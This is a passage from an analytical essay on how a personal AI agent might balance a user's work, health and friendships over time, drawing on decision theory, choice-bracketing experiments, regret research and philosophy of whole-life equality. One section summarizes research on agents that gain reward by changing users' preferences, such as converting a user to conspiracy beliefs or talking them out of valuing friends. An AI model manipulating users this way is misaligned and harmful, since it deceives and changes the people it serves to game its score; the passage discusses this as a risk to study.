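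The mother's preference for a coin toss violates axiom 1. If she is indifferent between Abby and Ben having the treat, the axiom requires her to be indifferent between the toss and either outcome. An agent that scores a plan by the minimum of its average totals also prefers a coin toss. In the two-step example, the toss scores 3. Once the coin has landed on work, going ahead yields (6, 0), which scores 0, while tossing again scores 3. If the agent reconsiders after every toss, it will keep tossing and never start.

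Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, distinguish three ways of handling such situations. A myopic agent does whatever looks best at each moment, so it tosses again. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them, which may mean not tossing at all. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan, as the mother does. Bradley and Stefánsson defend sticking to the result by arguing that a fair chance is itself a benefit, which ignoring the result takes away. If the mother tossed again whenever Abby won the first toss, Abby's overall chance would be only one quarter and Ben's would be three quarters.

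Andreoni and colleagues tested a similar situation with lottery tickets. A computer divided ten tickets unequally between two poor Kenyan families, and participants then divided another ten. Most divided theirs so that both families had the same total. Some participants then learned that the winning ticket was one of their ten, and could divide those ten again. The most common pattern, in 44% of cases, was to equalize the totals first and then switch to five tickets each. In 17% of cases, participants kept the division that equalized the totals. When offered the chance to rule out later changes, 41% took it and 30% preferred to stay flexible. Many apparently saw no conflict, because they were applying the same rule of equal chances both times.

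Ben may have a complaint if his mother denies him a fair chance, but a user's friendships gain nothing from having had a 50% chance of getting an evening. The defense of flipping a coin is therefore much weaker when the competing values belong to one person. An agent that follows a planned rotation instead of a coin flip has no reason to reconsider its first decision.

### When the user's values change

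So far, apart from the shift toward occasional play, the user's values have stayed the same while the agent's ranking of plans changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* notes that inconsistency may be inevitable in someone who changes so much that none of their concerns last. Even smaller changes in a user's values pose a problem for an agent.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to decide which instruction to follow. It may also have influenced her change of mind. If its training rewarded her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than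 encouraging her to eat well.

In one model, the agent's reward depends on the person's state of mind, which the agent's actions can change. For example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob objects to the first one, so its reward is −100, but it also turns him into a believer, and each later one has a reward of 100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third onward, so any agent that adds up Bob's reactions over three or more steps will choose to convert him.

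An agent that balances values could gain in a similar way. After six evenings of log A, the tallies are (4, 2, 0) and their product is 0. If the user stops caring about friends, only work and health remain, and the product rises to 8 with no extra evenings. That matches the score of log B, which covers all three values. An agent trained to maximize this score would benefit from persuading the user that friendship matters less than they thought.

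Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count.

| Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | The agent may gain by changing the user |
| The user at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The user at the start | The agent may lock in values the user would have outgrown |
| The user as they would have become without the agent | The agent can't help the user do better than that |
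| The user at each moment, if the agent leaves their development unchanged | Often the agent can do little or nothing |
| The user right now, looking one step ahead | The agent is less capable and may still influence the user |
| One version of the user that somebody has picked as the right one | Somebody has to pick it |
| Every version the user could become, none of whom may end up worse off than without the agent | Often the agent can do nothing |

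The third answer resembles the first-period dictatorship. It can even make the user unhappy with what they asked for. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An agent that follows his initial wishes pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

N-step commitment may not help, even though the agent regularly returns to the user's current preferences. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodic retraining may not be enough, since a person the agent has influenced may ask for more of the same. If the agent has talked the user out of caring about friends by the end of the month, it will plan the next month for a user who doesn't care about them.

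Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but not all. An agent with a short planning horizon can't carry out forms of influence that take many steps, and it has no reason to try those that bring benefits only after a long time. But other forms look attractive only to an agent with a short horizon. Clickbait, for example, raises engagement now and reduces trust later.

Balance over a long window doesn't always require planning far ahead. The rule behind log B, "pick the value that has gone longest without an evening", depends only on the past. An agent that follows it can keep three values balanced for years without predicting how the user will feel next month, and gains nothing if the user stops caring about one of them.

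## How people judge balance over a day and over a life

People also depart from their balanced plans, partly because of how many choices they consider at once. In their review *Choice Bracketing*, Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999) distinguish broad bracketing, which means assessing the consequences of many choices together, from narrow bracketing, which means assessing each choice in isolation. Bracketing is roughly the human counterpart of the window. They conclude that broad bracketing generally leads to better choices, though narrow bracketing is sometimes better, and that people often fail to bracket broadly even when they could.

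Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated seven of the reviewed studies with 896 Americans and found the expected effect in six. In one, participants chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and also between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. When they made the two choices separately, 61% took the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3% took the opposite pair. The popular pair gives a 25% chance of ending up $240 ahead and a 75% chance of ending up $760 behind. The opposite pair gives the same chances of ending up $250 ahead and $750 behind, so it is $10 better in either case.

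When Wong and Feldman presented each pair as a single gamble with the results already added up, 93% chose the better one. When they combined the options but left participants to add up the results, 36% did. Seeing the choices together therefore helped, but most people also needed the total, which an agent with a service record can provide.

Laboratory evidence suggests that few people bracket broadly without such help. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2024) gave participants decisions in two parts, where every good in the first part was a perfect substitute for one in the second. Only the combined result mattered, so a broad bracketer would have used the second part to make up for the first. Ellis and Freeman ruled out broad bracketing for 85% to 100% of participants in each of three experiments.

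### One concert, three budgets

Another of the repeated studies varied only the accounting period. Participants imagined being a poor student who had already spent $50 on entertainment and wanted to see a $30 concert.

| Budget | Day | Would go |
|---|---|---|
| $50 a week | Last day of the week | 45% |
| $200 a month | Seventh day of the month | 76% |
| $2,400 a year | Seventh day of the year | 73% |

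The weekly, monthly and yearly budgets allow nearly the same spending over a year. Yet switching from a weekly to a monthly budget changed many people's answers, but switching from monthly to yearly made no significant difference. Wong and Feldman suspect that the length of the period mattered less than whether the student had already spent the money for that period.

The same could happen with time. A user who sets aside three evenings a week for friends may refuse a fourth, but readily accept it if the agent describes the same allowance as 156 evenings a year.

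In a study from the 1990s, people ordered free but fattening bread puddings for a week at a conference. Those who ordered for the whole week at once chose 2.3 on average, while those who ordered separately for the weekdays and the weekend chose 4. One explanation is that people allow themselves a certain number of treats per period, with little regard for its length. Wong and Feldman found a much smaller gap, of about half a pudding, and splitting the week into seven separate days did not widen it further.

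Participants also chose how to arrange two pleasant and two unpleasant tasks over two Saturdays. They could read a novel on one Saturday and a driver's manual on the other, and plant flowers on one and pull weeds on the other.

| Arrangement | Planned reading and gardening separately | Planned both together |
|---|---|---|
| Both unpleasant tasks first | 72% | 10% |
| One of each on both Saturdays | 24% | 42% |
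| Both pleasant tasks first | 4% | 48% |

Joint planning produced more balanced Saturdays, as the original researchers had predicted. But it also made people far more likely to put both pleasant tasks first, which the prediction doesn't explain. Joint planning, or broad bracketing, therefore doesn't reliably balance each day. Wong and Feldman object to assuming that either method reveals what is best for people, and suggest comparing the results with each person's own goals.

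### More variety in the plan than on the day

A personal agent has to decide whether to ask its user for a weekly plan or for a choice each evening, and the answers may differ even if the user's tastes stay the same. In *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior*, Simonson (1990) had people choose snacks for three separate days. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose one on each day.

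Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, repeated the experiment with 378 students, who received one snack a week for three weeks. In the two basic conditions, 25 of 56 students who chose in advance picked three different snacks, compared with 3 of 41 who chose week by week. Letting students who chose in advance taste every snack first didn't reduce the variety they picked, so the difference doesn't seem to come from uncertainty about what they liked. It doesn't seem to come from forgetting either, because reminding students who chose weekly what they'd had before didn't increase their variety.

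In the second and third weeks, Read and Loewenstein asked students who had chosen their snacks in advance if they would now prefer something else. Among the 84 with complete answers, 37 wanted at least one change, and 31 of those changes led to less variety. The students couldn't swap their snacks, so they had little to gain by admitting a mistake.

One cause seems to be that people planning ahead treat long gaps as if they were short. Someone who has just eaten a chocolate bar may not want another, but a week later the first bar makes little difference to whether they want one. To test this, Read and Loewenstein asked 122 graduate students to choose three snacks for consecutive days and three for consecutive weeks, in either order. The table shows the average number of different snacks they chose.

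| Order of questions | Snacks a day apart | Snacks a week apart |
|---|---|---|
| Days first | 2.32 | 1.90 |
| Weeks first | 2.22 | 2.17 |

Students who first considered gaps of weeks wanted almost as much variety as students who first considered gaps of days. Students took the longer gap into account only if they had just thought about days.

Visits to relatives showed the same effect. Participants had to plan one weekend with friends and one with an aunt they disliked, six months apart. Of those who had first considered visits a week apart, 39% wanted to see the aunt first, compared with 75% of those who started with the six-month gap. An agent that asks how often a user wants to see friends might therefore get a more useful answer if it first contrasts weekly visits with monthly ones.

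The other cause is bracketing. On Halloween in 1993, Read and Loewenstein offered children two kinds of candy bar at two neighboring houses. All 13 children who took two bars at one house chose one of each kind. Of the 25 who took one bar at each house, only 12 ended up with both kinds, even though the choices were less than a minute apart. The children sought variety in what they took at a single house rather than in their combined candy from both.

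Read and Loewenstein point out that this is a source of dynamic inconsistency. Unlike the work-and-play example, it doesn't require different discount factors. A user may plan a mixed week on Sunday and then prefer the same activity every evening, simply because each evening has become a separate choice.

It is less clear that the user should get the same activity every evening. In *Which Is Better* (2001), participants chose audio tracks to hear in sequence. They liked sets with little variety most, but were more likely to choose varied sets when they chose all the tracks at once. So for snacks and songs, choices made in the moment seem the better guide. But a person who eats the same snack three times isn't neglecting anything. Read and Loewenstein say that people may benefit from planning several meals or exercise sessions together, because a varied diet and a mix of exercise are good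 for them. Friendship and health are probably more like diet than like snacks, but these experiments didn't test them.

### Do taxi drivers balance their books every day?

Taxi drivers who lease a cab for a shift can stop whenever they like, so their hours are some evidence of the period over which they weigh income against free time. Suppose a driver can earn $20 an hour on Monday and $30 an hour on Tuesday, and works 20 hours in total.

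| Rule | Hours on Monday | Hours on Tuesday | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after earning $240 each day | 12 | 8 | $480 |
| Work the same hours each day | 10 | 10 | $500 |
| Work longer on the better day | 8 | 12 | $520 |

A driver with a daily earnings target goes home early on the day when work pays best. The driver could have earned $40 more over two days by working the same 20 hours but moving some of them to the better-paying day.

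Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, concluded that many drivers work toward a daily earnings target. They measured the elasticity of hours, which is the percentage by which a driver's hours change when hourly earnings rise by 1%. A strict daily target gives an elasticity of −1, and the average among inexperienced drivers was close to that.

Economists have disputed this result ever since. Farber (2005), in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, looked instead at whether drivers stopped or continued after each trip, and found little evidence of income targets. Crawford and Meng later reanalyzed his data and concluded that drivers might have two daily targets, one for income and one for hours. Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, drew a random sample of drivers from electronic records of every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013.

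| Data | Size | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Camerer and colleagues, 1994 | 70 shifts by 13 drivers | Close to zero |
| Camerer and colleagues, 1988 and 1990 | 1,756 shifts | −1.3 to −0.9 |
| Farber, 2009 to 2013 | 5,047,343 shifts by 8,802 drivers | 0.59 |

These estimates all rely on what other drivers earned on the same day. Calculating hourly pay from a driver's own income and hours would bias the result, because a record that overstates a shift's length also understates its hourly pay, which makes long shifts look worse paid than they were. Without using other drivers' earnings, Farber's estimate is −0.10 instead of 0.59.

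Camerer and colleagues made a similar correction and still found negative figures. But their 1988 sample covers three days and their 1990 sample eight, so they had very few good and bad days to compare. Farber had 1,826 days, which makes his result much stronger evidence about drivers in general, although it doesn't rule out that some drivers have daily targets.

He also tested the popular idea that taxis are hard to find in the rain because drivers reach their earnings targets early. About 7% fewer taxis were on the road in rainy hours, but drivers earned no more per hour than in dry hours. Passengers were easier to find, but slower traffic canceled out the gain. Drivers probably stop because driving in the rain is unpleasant.

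Both sides find that experience matters. Camerer and colleagues found the clearest signs of daily income targets among newer drivers, and Farber found that drivers who stayed in the job learned to work longer when pay was better. People may start by balancing over a short period because it is simple, then lengthen it once they see the drawbacks.

A person's behavior can also look different over a day than over a month. Farber describes a field experiment by Fehr and Goette (2007) that varied the pay of bicycle messengers. In months with higher pay, the messengers worked more in total but less on each day they worked. An agent that looked only at single days would conclude that higher pay made them work less.

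The taxi dispute shows why an agent should be careful when inferring a user's window from behavior. A few days of records suggested that drivers worked toward a daily target, but five years of records didn't support this. The drivers were also balancing income against free time, which is simpler than balancing several values that each need attention.

### Guilt tonight, regret in ten years

Research on regret comes closest to comparing how people judge the same kind of trade-off over a short period and over a lifetime. In *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (1994), Gilovich and Medvec asked 32 adults to name the action and the failure to act that they most regretted, first from the past week and then from their whole lives. Looking back on the past week, 53% regretted the action more, but 84% regretted the failure to act more when looking back on their whole lives.

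Neglect is mostly a failure to act, so a user may hardly notice it this week and regret it years later. But recent regrets and old ones concern different events. Someone who didn't call a friend last week can still call tomorrow, while a friendship that ended ten years ago may be beyond repair. People may therefore regret old neglect more because of what it has led to, and not just because they judge it differently.

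Yeung and Feldman (2022), in *Revisiting the Temporal Pattern of Regret in Action Versus Inaction*, repeated four of the original studies with 988 Americans. Three showed the same pattern, with weaker effects, and the fourth didn't.

In *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), Kivetz and Keinan studied the choice between work and pleasure, which is closer to the one an agent faces. They found that people who had chosen work regretted it more when the choice lay further in the past. Guilt about indulgence faded with time, while the feeling of missing out on life's pleasures grew. Pitis's agent makes the opposite mistake, playing every day and continually postponing work.

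If an agent learns from ratings its user gives every evening, those ratings will reflect the guilt over an unfinished report but not the later regret about working too much. The agent could then learn to schedule more work than the user will later think was right, even if every rating was honest. Asking again after a year would help, but the agent would already have planned that year based on the evening ratings.

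The later judgment isn't necessarily the right one. Someone looking back on a deadline from ten years ago no longer feels its pressure and may underestimate what missing it would have meant. The evidence shows that people's judgments change over time, but which judgment should prevail is a philosophical question.

### Enough progress to stop

People also consider how much progress they have made on one goal when deciding whether to turn to another. In *Goals as Excuses or Guides* (2005), Fishbach and Dhar asked dieters to mark the distance between their current and ideal weight on a scale. For some, the scale ended at 5 pounds, and for others at 25. The same gap looks smaller on the longer scale, so dieters who used it felt closer to their goal. Afterward, 85% of them chose a chocolate bar over an apple, compared with 58% of those who used the shorter scale.

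The scale had no bearing on the dieters' real progress. An agent's report could have a similar effect. A user who reads "three of three sessions this week" might think they have done enough, but the same user might think they have barely begun if the report says "three of 156 this year".

Fishbach and Dhar also found that what people do next depends on how they interpret their past actions. People who see a workout as progress toward fitness feel free to pursue something else, while those who see it as a sign of commitment to fitness tend to continue. Users may therefore want balance at some times and focus at others, depending partly on how the agent describes what they have done.

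Related work on moral licensing is a reason for caution. Moral licensing is the tendency to behave less well after a good deed, as if the deed had earned some credit. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (2015), Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg combined 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which is fairly small. The same researchers had earlier failed three times to replicate one well-known experiment, the last time with 940 participants.

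Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?*, estimated what the average effect would be if journals published null results as readily as positive ones. One method gave 0.18 and the other −0.05, which amounts to no effect. Fishbach and Dhar's dieters weren't making a moral choice, so these figures don't refute that study. But a designer shouldn't assume that users keep an accurate internal account of when to switch from one value to another.

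### Measuring a balanced life

Psychologists who study life balance have had to choose how to measure it, as an agent's designer must. In *Life Balance and Well-Being* (2010), Sheldon, Cummins and Kamble asked people how much time they spent on different areas of life and how much they would ideally spend. The study treated a smaller gap between the two as better balance, and people with smaller gaps reported greater well-being.

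By this measure, balance doesn't require equal time. A user who wants half of their evenings for work is out of balance if the agent gives work only a third. This supports asking users what shares they want instead of assuming that every value should get the same share. The link with well-being is harder to interpret, because people who are happy for other reasons may also be more content with how they spend their time.

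The measure also does not specify a time period. If a user wants equal time for work, health and friends, log A shows a gap after three evenings but none after twelve. A questionnaire about "your life at the moment" leaves each person to decide whether that means this week or this year, so two people with the same schedule could answer differently.

None of these studies had people judge which of two schedules with equal totals was better balanced, so the comparison of logs A and B remains untested. A short survey would be enough to test it.

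### Do people discount past unfairness?

Kumar and Yeoh justify their fading record partly by saying that people discount distant events when they judge fairness. Their own experiments are simulations, so the claim depends on the research they cite, none of which is about fairness judgments. It shows that people think about distant events more abstractly, value outcomes less the further away they are in time, and become more forgiving as time passes.

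These sources bear only indirectly on the claim. For the second point, Kumar and Yeoh cite a review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), which is mainly about how people value future rewards. One of their sources on forgiveness, by Li, Leidner and colleagues (2021), is about violence between groups. Someone may forgive an old wrong and still think that the other side owes them something. A user who has neglected a friendship is also in an odd position, because they would be forgiving something that is partly their own fault.

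More direct evidence comes from *When the Future Feels Worse Than the Past* (Caruso, 2010), which found that people judged a bad deed more harshly when it was in the future than when it was equally far in the past. But this compares the past with the future, while a memory factor requires that unfairness from last year count for less than unfairness from last month.

The research on regret suggests that neglect can weigh more heavily on people as time passes, whereas a fading record gives it less weight. With an effective window of 30 days, an evening from a year ago has about four millionths of the weight of an evening today. Kumar and Yeoh chose their memory factors to see how well an agent would learn, so the factors aren't estimates of how quickly people forget.

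Researchers could directly test how much people discount old shortfalls by describing two users who each missed four evenings with friends, one last month and the other last year, and asking how many extra evenings an agent should now arrange for each. By varying the delay, they could see whether the answers shrink by a constant proportion each month, as they would with a memory factor. If the answers leveled off after a few months, an agent would need a record that keeps part of every old shortfall. If they didn't shrink at all, the only remaining reason to let shortfalls fade would be that it makes learning easier for the agent.

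## Whether neglect of a value can be made up later in life

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick pointed out that people often accept a loss now for a greater gain later, as when they sit through an unpleasant hour at the dentist to avoid years of toothache. He argued that a society can't do the same. If one person suffers so that another can benefit, the first only loses, because no larger being has both the loss and the gain. John Rawls had made a similar objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Thomas Nagel likewise held that giving up one person's happiness for another's is very different from giving up one pleasure for another within a single life.

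Philosophers call this idea the separateness of persons and have used it to object to trade-offs between people, but it does not rule out trade-offs within one life. Kappel (1997) notes in *Equality, Priority, and Time* that Rawls, Nagel and Ronald Dworkin all compare how people fare over whole lives. On this view, log A needs no justification, because the user who sees no friends for eight evenings is the same person who sees them on the next four. The window could be as long as that person's life.

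However, the argument only shows who can receive compensation, not whether one good can make up for another or how much would be enough.

### Budgeting for a whole life

*Justice between Age Groups* (Daniels, 1983) applies the whole-life view to health care by comparing two ways of rationing expensive life-extending treatments, such as dialysis. In the first, nobody over 70 receives them, which leaves enough money to develop several. In the second, the health service ignores age and either offers one such treatment to everyone who needs it or rations several by lottery. The second lowers younger people's chances of living a normal lifespan, though it may look fairer.

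Daniels suggests treating the division of health care between young and old as a question about a single life. Suppose a person has a fixed lifetime allowance of health care and must budget it in a single plan. They might reserve life-extending treatments for their younger years and use the savings for support services in old age. This rule treats the young and the old differently, but if everyone lives under it all their lives, it treats each person equally over a lifetime. The person must budget without knowing their own age, because a 30-year-old might otherwise leave too little for old age.

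An agent could similarly ask its user how they would divide the next ten years if they didn't know which of those years they were in now. Someone facing a deadline may give work too much weight, and someone on vacation too little. The answer can vary from year to year. A planner might put mountain climbing early and leave more reading for later. But a planner who cared only about the lifetime total could leave one stage of life with almost nothing, so Daniels also considers the range of opportunities that is normal for each age.

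### Lives that swap places

Kappel recounts an example by Larry Temkin in which Job1 is healthy, wealthy and loved, while Job2 is a sick and lonely beggar. After forty years they swap places, so their lives are equally good overall. An egalitarian who looks only at whole lives has no objection to this. Dennis McKerlie raised the same problem about age. Elderly people could be far worse off than the young, and whole-life equality would allow it as long as everyone had been well off when they were young.

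Galanis and Veneziani's *Equality of when?* compares three views of what egalitarians should equalize: how well people fare over their complete lives, in simultaneous segments of their lives (such as this year), or in corresponding segments (such as youth, even if they were young at different times). These views can disagree even in simple cases. In the table, each person lives for two periods, and the numbers show how well they fare in each.

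| Case | Person A | Person B | Complete lives | Simultaneous segments | Corresponding segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both born at the same time | 8, then 2 | 2, then 8 | Equal | Unequal | Unequal |
| B born one period later | 8, then 2 | 8, then 2 | Equal | Unequal | Equal |
| B born one period later | 8, then 2 | 2, then 8 | Equal | Equal | Unequal |

For an agent, the choice matters most when the user adopts a value late. In the earlier example, work, health and friends had shared 60 evenings when the user took up the piano. Each view gives the piano a different number of the next 60 evenings:

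| What the agent equalizes | Evenings for the piano | Evenings for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Totals since the agent started | 30 | 10 |
| The first 60 evenings of each value | 20 | 13⅓ |
| The next 60 evenings | 15 | 15 |

Starting the piano's record at the average of the others has the same effect as the last row. The middle row suits a new interest that needs as much attention at first as the older ones once received.

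The examples of Job1 and Job2 don't support any particular short window. Jecker (2023) discusses the philosopher Juliana Bidadanure's point that whether two people are equal "at a time" depends on an arbitrary choice of time segment. Comparing logs A and B raises the same problem, since they differ over three evenings but not over twelve.

Kappel prefers to explain such examples by the priority view, on which a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off, rather than by the importance of equality. Job2's forty years of misery would then be just as bad if Job1 had never existed. The priority view also avoids the "levelling down" objection, that valuing equality implies making Job1 miserable too would be an improvement in one respect. An agent rewarded only for keeping its tallies close together could similarly improve its score by canceling an evening of work and leaving the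 evening empty. Scoring the agent by the minimum or the product of its tallies never rewards this.

### Which objections apply to one person's values

Job2 is a person who suffers for forty years. Friendship is a value and can't suffer, so if anyone suffers during the first eight evenings of log A, it is the user, and how badly depends on everything else in their life. Six months without exercise may be harmless in a happy period, while a month without friends may be harmful after a bereavement. The objection still gives the agent a reason to keep the user from faring too badly at any time, but the agent can do that without serving every value equally.

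In *Dimensions of Equality*, McKerlie goes further and argues that equality and priority can reasonably apply to particular dimensions of a life, to particular times and to choices about one person. This is the closest philosophical support for balancing values as if they were people. On a related question, Kappel suspects that it is confused to call a life worse just because it contains great suffering and great happiness instead of the same total spread more evenly.

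Bidadanure (2023) argues that taking turns doesn't make up for domination. Her paper *Justice Across Ages*, a reply to critics of her book of the same name, discusses an example by one of those critics, Devon Cass, in which two flatmates share chores. If one cleans this week and the other cleans next week, the burdens even out. But if one flatmate rules over the other and they swap roles every year, Bidadanure replies, the second year doesn't cancel out the first, because they never live as equals. This objection doesn't apply to a user's competing values, because one value can't dominate another in this sense, even if work takes up every evening and leaves none for friendship.

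In another of Cass's examples, which partly applies to a single user, everybody has free speech but only during certain parts of their lives. Bidadanure's main objection is again that people couldn't relate to each other as equals. Cass objects instead that people have a continuous interest in living autonomously. Bidadanure agrees that this matters but thinks the problem is that people have too little, not that they are unequal. For a single user, having too little is enough reason to object, so an agent shouldn't put off the user's sleep, medication or chance to question its plan while it serves other values.

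Harb (2023) summarizes the principles in Bidadanure's book. One is to follow what an impartial planner would choose for a single whole life, which requires enough at every stage and favors early investments that pay off for longer. Another requires young and old to be able to relate as equals at all times. The first can guide an agent that serves one person, but the second can't, because it is about relations between people. Gosseries (2023), in *Complete Life Equality, Sufficiency And Efficiency*, accepts extra requirements for each stage of life but thinks Bidadanure's demand for sufficiency goes too far, and suggests revisability as another kind of requirement. An agent might apply this by never letting a value decline so far that the user can't return to it.

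Some of the user's values also involve other people, to whom the separateness of persons fully applies. A parent who works through a child's first ten years and devotes the next ten to family may end up with a balanced record. The parent can perhaps make up for the lost time in their own life, but the child has only one early childhood, and the parent's career doesn't compensate the child for the parent's absence. A record of the user's values alone leaves out the child's loss.

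### Offsetting a loss or redeeming it

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) rejects the whole-life view's usual assumption that a life is as good as the sum of its parts. He imagines one life that begins with deprivation and ends in success and a peaceful retirement, and another that begins happily and ends in misery. He expects most people to prefer the life that improves, even if each of its moments matches an equally good moment in the other. He adds that if well-being were a simple sum, the reader of a biography could conclude from a happy childhood that its subject was already "fifteen years to the good", but few readers think this way.

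Velleman doesn't think later years count for more. A politician who knew nothing else about their life might not care whether their ten successful years came in their thirties or their fifties. They would care if the early success came before a collapse and the late success rewarded a long struggle. Winning the lottery could also end the struggle and might make the politician just as well off from day to day, but it wouldn't make the struggle worthwhile.

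He makes the same point about marriage. In one life, ten unhappy years end in divorce, and a happy second marriage follows. In the other, after ten equally unhappy years, the couple work through their problems and become happy together. The two lives may be equally good at every moment. But in the first, the later happiness only offsets the bad years, while in the second it redeems them, because those years become part of how the couple found happiness.

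Suppose a user neglects an old friend for a year to finish a book, and the agent then arranges twelve extra evenings with new acquaintances. The evenings make up for the lost time with friends, but they may not repair the old friendship. In Velleman's terms, the agent has offset the loss, whereas repairing the old friendship might have redeemed it. To tell the difference, the agent would have to record whom the user neglected and why.

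Velleman concludes that no algorithm can compute a life's value from amounts of momentary well-being, even if it takes their order into account. If he is right, no balance measure discussed so far can fully account for what makes a life good, whatever period it covers.

Velleman also argues that a person's interests at a particular moment have a claim of their own, which their interest in a good life doesn't automatically override. A happy adulthood may compensate for a miserable youth, he writes, but it doesn't make the youth any less miserable. He contrasts these momentary interests with financial ones, which have no independent claim because a person can choose when to take a financial point of view but can't choose to stop living in the present. Velleman gives no formula for weighing momentary interests against the interest in a good life, so a designer who accepts his view has to consider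 both without one.

Some philosophers still defend the simpler picture. *A new well-being atomism* (2022) holds that a life's value depends only on the value of each moment, and that a suitable account of momentary well-being can answer the critics. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, finds it plausible that lives are better when they improve, but asks what would explain this. Even if the simpler picture is right, an agent that counts evenings isn't measuring well-being, because four evenings with friends can be worth very different amounts to the user.

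### The well-rounded life

*The Well-Rounded Life* (Hurka, 1987) discusses the idea that a balance of different goods, such as knowledge and achievement, can itself make a life better. On this view, the more a life has of one good relative to another, the less a further unit of it adds. Hurka also considers the practical advantages and disadvantages of seeking balance, and concludes that the best life for most people is moderately specialized.

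Suppose, for example, that a user has twelve months and six possible pursuits. Each takes two months to learn and then yields one unit of achievement per month. A plan's score is the sum of the square roots of the achievement in each pursuit, which rewards balance (it ranks plans the same way as α-fairness with α = ½).

| Number of pursuits | Achievement in each | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.16 |
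| 2 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 3.16 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

Over one year, pursuing three is best, even though the score favors balance, because learning all six would take the whole year. Over two years, pursuing all six is best and scores 8.49, compared with 7.35 for keeping to the same three throughout. The user could learn three in the first year and the other three in the second, so that each year is specialized but the two years together are balanced.

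Hurka's idea therefore gives an agent a reason to serve values in turn over a long window. The idea concerns what a life contains, so the order of the pursuits doesn't matter in itself, though for Velleman it might. The example also assumes that achievements last, but a language may survive a year of neglect better than a friendship does. Hurka's later book *The Best Things in Life* discusses a further question, whether steady, moderate amounts of good things are better than great highs and lows.

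### Settling decisions separately or together

Someone unsure which moral theory is right faces a problem similar to that of a user with competing values. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) treats the theories as parties that bargain with each other, and uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains over a fallback outcome. If the parties have equal weights and the fallback is zero, this is the product measure used for the twelve evenings.

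The result of bargaining between moral theories can depend on how many decisions one bargain covers. In one example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. One theory gives most weight to the donation, and the other to the killing. If Jenny settles each decision separately, she should toss a coin for each under this method. If she settles them together, she should follow each theory on the decision to which it gives more weight.

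The same thing can happen with a user's values. Suppose that on Tuesday the user can either prepare for a job interview, worth 9 points for work, or go for drinks, worth 1 point for friendship. On Saturday they can either attend a close friend's wedding, worth 9 points for friendship, or answer email, worth 1 point for work.

| Tuesday and Saturday | Work | Friends | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview preparation and email | 10 | 0 | 0 |
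| Interview preparation and wedding | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| Drinks and email | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drinks and wedding | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If the agent plans Tuesday and Saturday together, the best plan is to prepare for the interview and attend the wedding. Suppose instead that it considers Tuesday separately and prepares for the interview with probability *p*. On average, work gets 9*p* and friends get 1 − *p*, so the product is 9*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = ½. The 9 doesn't affect the best *p*, so the agent ignores how much more is at stake for work. The same happens on Saturday, so the agent in effect tosses a coin each day. Each value then gets 5 on average instead of 9, and one time in four the user misses both the interview preparation and the wedding.

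A service record doesn't reliably solve this. On Tuesday, both choices give a product of zero because each leaves one value with nothing. If the agent breaks the tie in favor of drinks, the tally is (0, 1). On Saturday, email would raise it to (1, 1), with a product of 1, while the wedding would raise it to (0, 10), with a product of 0, so the agent skips the wedding. To avoid this, the agent has to consider future choices as well as its record of past ones.

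Maximizing a sum avoids the problem because the agent picks the larger number each day. But a sum, unlike the product, depends on the units used to measure each value. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a version of the sum in 2019, but the published version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* calls it an open question which approach is better.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version of the product also helps with the problem that a person's values, unlike the members of a group, can't be counted exactly. If a user divides twelve evenings between work and health, the plain product is highest when each gets six. If the agent lists health as two values, exercise and cooking, each of the three gets four, so health gets eight in total. Their version raises each theory's gain to the power of its weight, which is the person's confidence in that theory. With weights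 of ½ for work and ¼ each for exercise and cooking, the best division is 6, 3 and 3, so splitting health in two no longer gives it more time.

In principle, one bargain should cover all of a person's decisions, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this completely impractical, and no smaller grouping is the obvious choice. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a version in which each theory receives resources in proportion to the person's confidence in it. If Tuesday were reserved for friends and Saturday for work, swapping the days would serve both values better, but the agent would find this swap only by considering both days together. An agent could start with the decisions it already knows about and look for ones where the stakes differ most between values. Bargains that cover many years have the further drawback that making up for a value neglected early depends on the agent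 and on a user whose priorities may have changed.

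## What language-model agents do with several goals on long runs

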